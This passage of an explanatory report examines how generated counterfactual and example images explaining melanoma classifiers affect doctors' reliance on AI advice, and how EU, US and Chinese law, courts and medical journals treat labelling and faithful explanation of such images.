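Participants also gave their own diagnosis of each X-ray, to help them keep it separate from the classifier's. The study did not compare the accuracy of these diagnoses between groups, and every group received explanations. Mertes and colleagues designed their counterfactuals to exaggerate changes so that lay people would notice them, and warn that this might not suit experts. The experiment supports using counterfactuals to teach people how a classifier behaves. This could help doctors recognise the classifier's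 typical mistakes, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

### Following right advice and wrong advice

An explanation can raise a team's accuracy just by making people agree with the software more often. Suppose a classifier is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors follow it 70% of the time whether or not it is right. They follow 56 correct answers and reject 6 wrong ones, so they respond appropriately in 62 cases. If a persuasive explanation makes them follow it 90% of the time, the total rises to 74. They are no better at spotting errors, and they now accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 14.

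*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. The share of appropriate responses rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as the display became more detailed, breaking the advice down by type of data and adding explanations. But the displays changed how often people followed the advice, not how well they told good advice from bad. Across all displays, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases.

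The most useful experiment on skin lesions used real images as examples. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from moles with help from an AI that was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Three of the four groups each also saw one type of explanation: a heatmap, similar real images with the same label, or text written by GPT-4V, a language model since replaced by newer ones. The table shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed with the AI's help.

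| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar real images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with people shown only the AI's answer, people who also saw similar images did 2.3 points better when the AI was right and 2.4 points worse when it was wrong, as would happen if the images made them agree with the AI more often. The difference is small enough to be chance, and only the written explanation did significantly more harm than the answer alone. If the effects stayed the same with a weaker AI, it would have to be right about 61% of the time before people shown its answer and similar images did better than people working alone.

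Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that expertise protected them. That may be partly true, but the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives the researchers' view some support, because more of the students were fully deferential, meaning they were right only where the AI was right. However, this measure also counts people who would have missed the other cases even without its advice.

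Explanations gave these doctors no measurable benefit over the AI's prediction alone. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. On average they did, but even the difference between the prediction alone and the written explanation, the least helpful of the four displays, was not significant (P = 0.27).

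Doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before forming their own view. The share who were fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first, though final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before the software shows anything, which would be easy to build into the skin-lesion screen.

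Some ways of showing examples may encourage people to check a label instead of simply agreeing with it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a display that retrieves real X-rays with a similar label and leaves the doctor to decide whether they match the patient's. Clinicians' accuracy rose, particularly among radiologists who were unsure of their diagnosis. If the retrieved images look nothing like the patient's X-ray, the mismatch is a warning that the label may be wrong. An explainer that generates its examples from the patient's photograph largely removes that warning, because the examples will resemble the patient's lesion even when the label is wrong.

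Counter-exemplars are the more promising part of ABELE's display. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which explanations supporting an alternative answer reduced over-reliance, compared with explanations supporting the AI's answer. A generated mole that closely resembles the lesion the AI classified as melanoma could have the same effect, by reminding the doctor that a mole can look like this. But it could increase over-reliance if the doctor notices a small difference and concludes that the software has ruled out a mole. Participants in the ABELE survey rated exemplars as more helpful than counter-exemplars, but people may find an example helpful because it reassures them.

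### Telling people that the examples are generated

Labelling examples as generated might make doctors more careful with them, or lead doctors to dismiss them altogether. The nearest evidence comes from *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays*, the study mentioned earlier that showed people pairs of real and altered images. Its 26 medical students and 16 doctors also diagnosed 36 single X-rays. Halfway through, the researchers told them that the remaining images would be a mix of real and generated ones. Accuracy, scored by how close a slider was to the correct answer, went from 61.9% to about 63%, and confidence fell by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 6. Neither change was significant.

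This is weak evidence about explanations, because participants were diagnosing the generated images, had no classifier to agree or disagree with, and weren't told which images were generated. Practice could also have hidden an effect, since everyone heard the announcement at the same point. In the second half, participants did worse on generated images than on real ones and were less confident about them, but the cause may be the quality of the images rather than the announcement.

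There seems to be no published trial that measures whether labelling generated examples changes how far doctors rely on a classifier, or that compares generated with retrieved examples for the same decisions. Such a trial would need dermatologists, lesions with biopsy results, and five groups:

1. The classifier's answer and probability alone.
2. The same, with generated examples whose source the screen does not state.
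3. The same generated examples, labelled as generated.
4. Retrieved cases, labelled as real, with their confirmed diagnoses.
5. Generated examples labelled as generated, but made for another patient whose lesion received the same label.

Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of the label, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether honestly labelled real cases work better than generated ones. The fifth group is a placebo that sees examples made for someone else's lesion. If these change as many decisions as examples made for the patient's lesion, doctors are responding to the presence of supporting pictures rather than their content. For a fair comparison, every group that sees examples should see the same number for and against the classifier's answer.

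Each dermatologist would first record a probability of melanoma and decide whether to take a biopsy, then see the screen and answer again. The main outcome would be how often they follow the classifier, reported separately for when it is right and when it is wrong. The wrong answers should be the classifier's own errors, because an explainer may produce less convincing pictures for these than for errors the researchers invent. These errors should include both missed melanomas and false alarms, which have very different consequences for the patient.

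The size of the trial depends on how many of the classifier's wrong answers each doctor sees. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in how often doctors follow wrong advice, each group needs about 350 independent judgements of misclassified cases. If each doctor sees 20 lesions, four of them misclassified, and answers from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.05, that means about 100 doctors in each group, or 500 in all. Showing each doctor more errors would reduce the number of doctors needed, but doctors might learn to distrust a classifier that is often wrong. The misclassified lesions should come from a large pool so that the result does not depend on a few unusual pictures.

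In the last part of the chest X-ray study, participants chose follow-up steps for each patient, learned whether the image was real or generated, and chose again. The dermatologists in the second group could do the same after their second answer. This would show whether learning an image's source changes an individual doctor's decision, and whether the doctors who change their minds are mostly the ones the classifier had misled.

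## What has to be disclosed, and to whom

Researchers may show one group of doctors generated examples without a label, but a hospital in the European Union usually can't do this in ordinary care. Since August 2026, EU law has required the makers of generative software to mark its output and professional users to label some of it. Separate rules entitle some people to a true account of a decision about them. A hospital can meet the labelling rules and still break these, because a correctly labelled picture can misrepresent what the classifier relied on.

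### Marking and labelling in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. For the skin-lesion screen, the company that sells the explainer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds its own explainer is both. Under Article 50 of the Act, the provider must mark generated images so that software can recognise them, and the deployer must label deep fakes for the people who see them.

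The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets Article 50, but they aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On the Commission's reading, the provider must supply both a machine-readable mark and a way for other people to detect it, so a watermark that only the maker can read is not enough. The mark must also survive common alterations as far as is technically feasible. The DICOM attribute would probably fall short by itself, because ordinary export removes it. The Commission accepts weaker metadata only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system that keeps its output inside the vehicle.

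Some explanations need no mark. The guidelines exempt heatmaps, contours and similar annotations in medical devices, as well as software that only selects existing content, which should cover retrieved examples. Exemption depends on whether the meaning changes, so a counterfactual that turns a melanoma into a mole does not qualify, even if it alters fewer pixels than a heatmap does.

Another exemption covers business software whose output is strictly technical, is seen only by a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and is not meant to be shared outside them. Counterfactuals that a developer's own engineers use to audit a classifier might qualify. The skin-lesion screen probably wouldn't, because the Commission's examples of technical output are things like engineering designs, and a doctor may well show the patient the screen.

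Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave some providers longer. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That period has ended. It never covered the labelling of deep fakes, as AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, points out. Nobody has to mark images generated before 2 August. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies.

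The Act excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, and it also excludes the output of those systems. Visual Turing tests would be pointless if the generated images were labelled, and the guidelines give a similar example in which researchers test whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human one. The trial proposed in the previous section could therefore keep its unlabelled group if the researchers built the explainer for the study and used archived photographs. If they used a commercial explainer on patients awaiting a diagnosis, the exclusion would probably not apply.

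### Whether a lesion that belongs to nobody is a deep fake

The hospital has to add a visible label only to deep fakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. A counterfactual resembles an existing person's skin because it is an altered copy of the patient's photograph. The artificial melanomas are harder to classify because no real person has those lesions.

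A literal reading of "existing" would exclude generated examples. The European Commission reads the word more broadly, to include anything that "can plausibly exist", and gives dragons and elephants driving cars as examples of what it excludes. A convincing generated image of a melanoma clearly fits the Commission's reading. The Court of Justice could still prefer the literal one.

The rest of the definition depends on the audience. The Commission considers the setting and what foreseeable viewers expect, whether or not anyone intends to deceive them. A dermatologist trained to use the software knows that the examples are artificial, so they might not falsely appear authentic to her. A patient who sees the same screen might take them for photographs of other patients. The same picture could be a deep fake in one consultation and not in another. A hospital doesn't have to anticipate every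 later copy, but it can easily foresee that patients will see the screen and that colleagues will receive letters. Labelling every picture is simpler than deciding case by case which ones need a label.

The label must be visible without special software or extra steps. A notice that appears only in a manual or deep in a menu doesn't count. The duty also applies to each person who sees the image, so telling the doctors during training does not remove the duty to tell the patient.

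A hospital can take the wording of its labels from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. It had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, by the Commission's count. Signatories use a label built around the letters "AI", and the code encourages them to add whether AI generated or modified the content. In user tests across several countries, labels with the extra word were clearer and easier to notice. An artificial melanoma image would be labelled "AI generated" and a counterfactual "AI modified", ideally with a note of what had changed.

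The code normally requires the label to be, or appear to be, on the image. In a closed professional setting, such as staff training, the label may be elsewhere in the software. Putting the words inside the image is still better, because they stay with most copies.

The code's drafters state that the label concerns the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. An "AI generated" label is therefore correct even on a completely unfaithful example.

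### Rules on giving a true account of a decision

Software that helps diagnose melanoma is normally "high-risk" under the AI Act, because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what the system can provide to help explain its output. The provider does not have to add an explainer to comply, but instructions that present unfaithful generated examples as the classifier's reasons encourage the misinterpretation that Article 13 is meant to prevent.

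Article 13 doesn't yet apply to such a classifier. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety law until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin. The requirements may also be narrower by then. A new provision, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), can limit Article 13 where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects.

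The melanoma patient has no claim under Article 86, which gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, whereas diagnostic software is high-risk under a separate category, as a medical device. The duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them has the same limit. Both articles would be relevant if an insurer used the classifier to price health insurance, but the high-risk rules for Annex III uses start only on 2 December 2027.

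Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an older law, prohibits text and pictures that could mislead users or patients by attributing functions to a device that it doesn't have. A maker who advertises that "these images show why the software diagnosed melanoma" without having tested the claim risks breaking that rule, and labelling each picture "AI generated" would not make the claim true.

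The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a more direct right to an explanation. Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in case C-203/22, summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient.

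The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It suggested that an appropriate explanation could tell her how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual statements that Wachter and colleagues proposed for loan decisions in 2017.

A company can't avoid the duty by sending the customer an algorithm. The legal news site Mondaq reports that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the process would satisfy the Court, because neither is concise and intelligible. ABELE's rule that "feature 7 is above −1.01" would fail for the same reason. It also describes ABELE's decision tree, not the procedure the classifier applied. A company that considers its method a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court,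 which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court also considered the possibility that the company had told the customer a different result from the one it had calculated. According to Mondaq, the company would then have to explain the result it had calculated. The same problem could arise if a hospital updated its classifier and then generated new pictures to explain an old decision.

The GDPR right will often not help the melanoma patient, because a dermatologist makes the diagnosis. It would probably apply if an online clinic automatically turned away everyone whose lesion the classifier labelled benign. The position is less certain when a doctor makes the diagnosis but almost always follows the classifier. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A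 patient could argue that the same reasoning applies to the classifier's output, but the Court has not decided this for medicine.

Suppose the right does apply, and the clinic sends the patient the earlier counterfactual, which has a smoother border and no ruler. The clinic could truthfully say that the classifier labels this altered photograph a mole, but not that the irregular border led to the diagnosis, because the ruler led to it. To describe how the classifier used the photograph, the clinic would have to report what happens when each feature is changed separately.

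The table shows how the EU rules would treat an example that is clearly labelled but unfaithful.

| Rule | Does it apply to the melanoma screen in December 2026? | Would an unfaithful but labelled example comply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Not until August 2028 | Probably not, if the instructions present it as the reason |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Not as the only explanation, where the article applies |
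| Medical Device Regulation, Article 7 | Yes | Not if the maker claims that it shows the reason |
| GDPR, right to information | Only if the decision is automated | No |

### The United States and China

The United States has no general counterpart to these EU rules. In medicine, the main regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress removed some software that supports doctors' decisions from the FDA's authority, but not software that analyses medical images, so the skin-lesion classifier is still a medical device. Federal law treats a device as misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular". Labelling includes graphic material that accompanies a device, so it may include an explanation shown on the screen.

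The FDA's advice on transparency is more detailed but not binding. In June 2024, the agency published principles with the British and Canadian regulators for devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations and, when available, the logic behind its output. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 includes a sample model card, a short summary of how developers built and tested a model. A maker could report tests of faithfulness on such a card.

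California's AI Transparency Act is closer to Article 50 and is due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must embed hidden marks in generated images that give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. The Act covers only publicly accessible generators with more than a million monthly users, so it would not cover a hospital's explainer on its own. But if the explainer's maker licensed a large public image model, the licence would have to require the maker to preserve the model's ability to add hidden marks.

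Other state laws regulate the use of AI in medicine. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires a disclaimer when generative AI produces a written or spoken message about a patient's clinical information and no licensed professional reviews it. Neither law clearly requires the doctor to say that the melanomas on the screen are artificial.

Under American law, a lender who refuses credit must give specific reasons, and the official commentary on the rule requires these to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored". For the loan applicant in the earlier example, a generated profile of a similar but successful borrower would not meet this requirement if it left the lender's actual reasons unclear.

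China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require online services to add visible labels to generated content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. A service may supply an image without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. The measures focus on online services, so a tool used only inside a hospital may fall outside them. They do not require an explanation of why a classifier reached its decision.

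### Evidence and illustration in court

Suppose a patient sues over a missed melanoma in an American federal court, and an expert shows the jury an artificial melanoma to explain what a blue-whitish veil looks like. The picture is an illustrative aid. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, the judge may allow it unless the risk of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its usefulness. It is not evidence, and the jury normally can't have it while deliberating.

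If the patient's lawyer uses a counterfactual image to prove that the classifier ignored the lesion and relied on a ruler, an expert would have to satisfy the judge under Rule 702 that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably. Tests with planted shortcuts and tests on real photographs would help show reliability, but a high score in a visual Turing test would not. The image also could not prove that the patient's lesion looked benign, because the artificial mole's appearance depends on the generator.

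The images on the screen can also be evidence of what the doctor saw. For that purpose, the court needs the same images the doctor was shown, whether or not they are faithful. Many generators produce different images each time, so the hospital should save the ones that were displayed.

Judges have proposed a Rule 707 for cases in which a party offers a machine's output without an expert. It would apply Rule 702's reliability test to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The public comment period ended in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

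A Washington state court faced a related problem in *State v. Puloka* in 2024, when the defence in a murder trial wanted to show a phone video that AI software had sharpened. The judge excluded the enhanced version, partly because forensic video experts had not accepted the method and it was unclear what the software had added. The court could do without it because the original recording still existed, but an artificial melanoma has no original for comparison.

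Courts have more experience with invented legal precedents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023 on two lawyers and their firm for submitting judicial decisions invented by ChatGPT and then standing by them when challenged. The other side's lawyers could not find the decisions. A failed search is good evidence that a precedent is false, because courts publish or register their decisions. But failing to find a photograph of a lesion in an archive is almost no evidence that it is fake, because most photographs of real lesions are in private medical records.

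A retrieved example's archive number links it to a patient's record and perhaps a biopsy. The maker of a generated example can make it partly traceable by recording the patient's original image, the versions of both models, every setting and the random starting numbers. Someone with access to the same software could then regenerate the picture and confirm where it came from, but the record would not show that the lesion ever existed or that the example was faithful.

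### Scientific and medical journals

Major journals restrict generated images but make exceptions for research on AI. *Nature* announced in 2023 that it would not publish them except in articles specifically about AI. The *Science* journals require permission from the editors, who may give it for papers about AI. *JAMA*'s 2024 instructions discourage AI-created content unless it is part of the research method. Authors who include it must describe it and name the tool, its version and its manufacturer.

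A paper that evaluates ABELE could therefore print the artificial melanomas ABELE generates if it labels them and describes the method, but a case report could not present one as an image of the patient's disease. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also asks authors to disclose how they used AI and holds them responsible for the result.

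These policies deal mainly with origin. CLAIM, a widely used checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, also covers faithfulness, because authors who follow it must describe any method they used to explain a model and how they validated that method. To answer that item properly, authors should report how many examples they generated, how they chose those in the figures, and what happened when they changed the classifier or planted a shortcut, in addition to how realistic the pictures look. Journals could apply the same standard to figures outside medicine, where a generated example of a defective machine part can also mislead readers.

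### A sample disclosure for the melanoma screen

The sample below is for the screen with four artificial melanomas and one artificial mole. The product details and figures are invented. Each picture has the words "AI GENERATED, NOT A PATIENT" written into it, and the following text appears underneath:

> These five images are AI-generated. They are not photographs of patients or evidence about this patient's lesion. LesionGen 2.1 generated them by varying this patient's photograph. The labels "melanoma" and "mole" come from the classifier, SkinClass 3.4, and no doctor or biopsy has confirmed them. The software generated 200 images, rejected 60 as unrealistic, and from the rest automatically chose the four melanomas and one mole closest to the patient's photograph. In tests with a classifier trained to rely on rulers, such images revealed the ruler in 142 of 200 cases. Nobody has tested whether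 these five images show what SkinClass relied on for this patient.

The table separates legal requirements from good practice for a hospital in the EU in December 2026.

| Item | Who provides it, and to whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visible "AI generated" label | Hospital, to everyone who sees the image | Required if the image is a deep fake, otherwise good practice |
| Hidden mark and a way to detect it | Maker, to anyone who may need to check the image | Required |
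| Name and version of the generator | Maker, to the hospital and doctor | Good practice |
| Source of the diagnostic labels | Maker, to the doctor | Good practice, but leaving it out could make the display misleading |
| How the software selected the images | Maker, to the doctor | Good practice |
| Results of faithfulness tests | Maker, to the hospital and doctor | Good practice, but any claim to explain the decision must not mislead |
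| "Not evidence about this patient" | Maker and hospital, to the doctor and patient | Good practice |

Doctors may ignore these disclosures. The Commission's user tests measured whether people noticed and understood the labels, but not whether they made better decisions. In the chest X-ray study from the previous section, telling participants that some images were generated did not measurably change their accuracy. A long disclosure could protect the maker more than the patient, because the company could point to the sentence about untested faithfulness after a doctor had trusted the pictures.

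Even if the dermatologist ignores the label on the image, it is still useful to anyone who later sees a copy. But information about faithfulness helps the patient only if someone acts on it before the diagnosis. The hospital should do this when it buys the software, rather than leave it to a doctor during an appointment. If the maker has no faithfulness results to disclose, the hospital can switch the pictures off and show only the classifier's answer.
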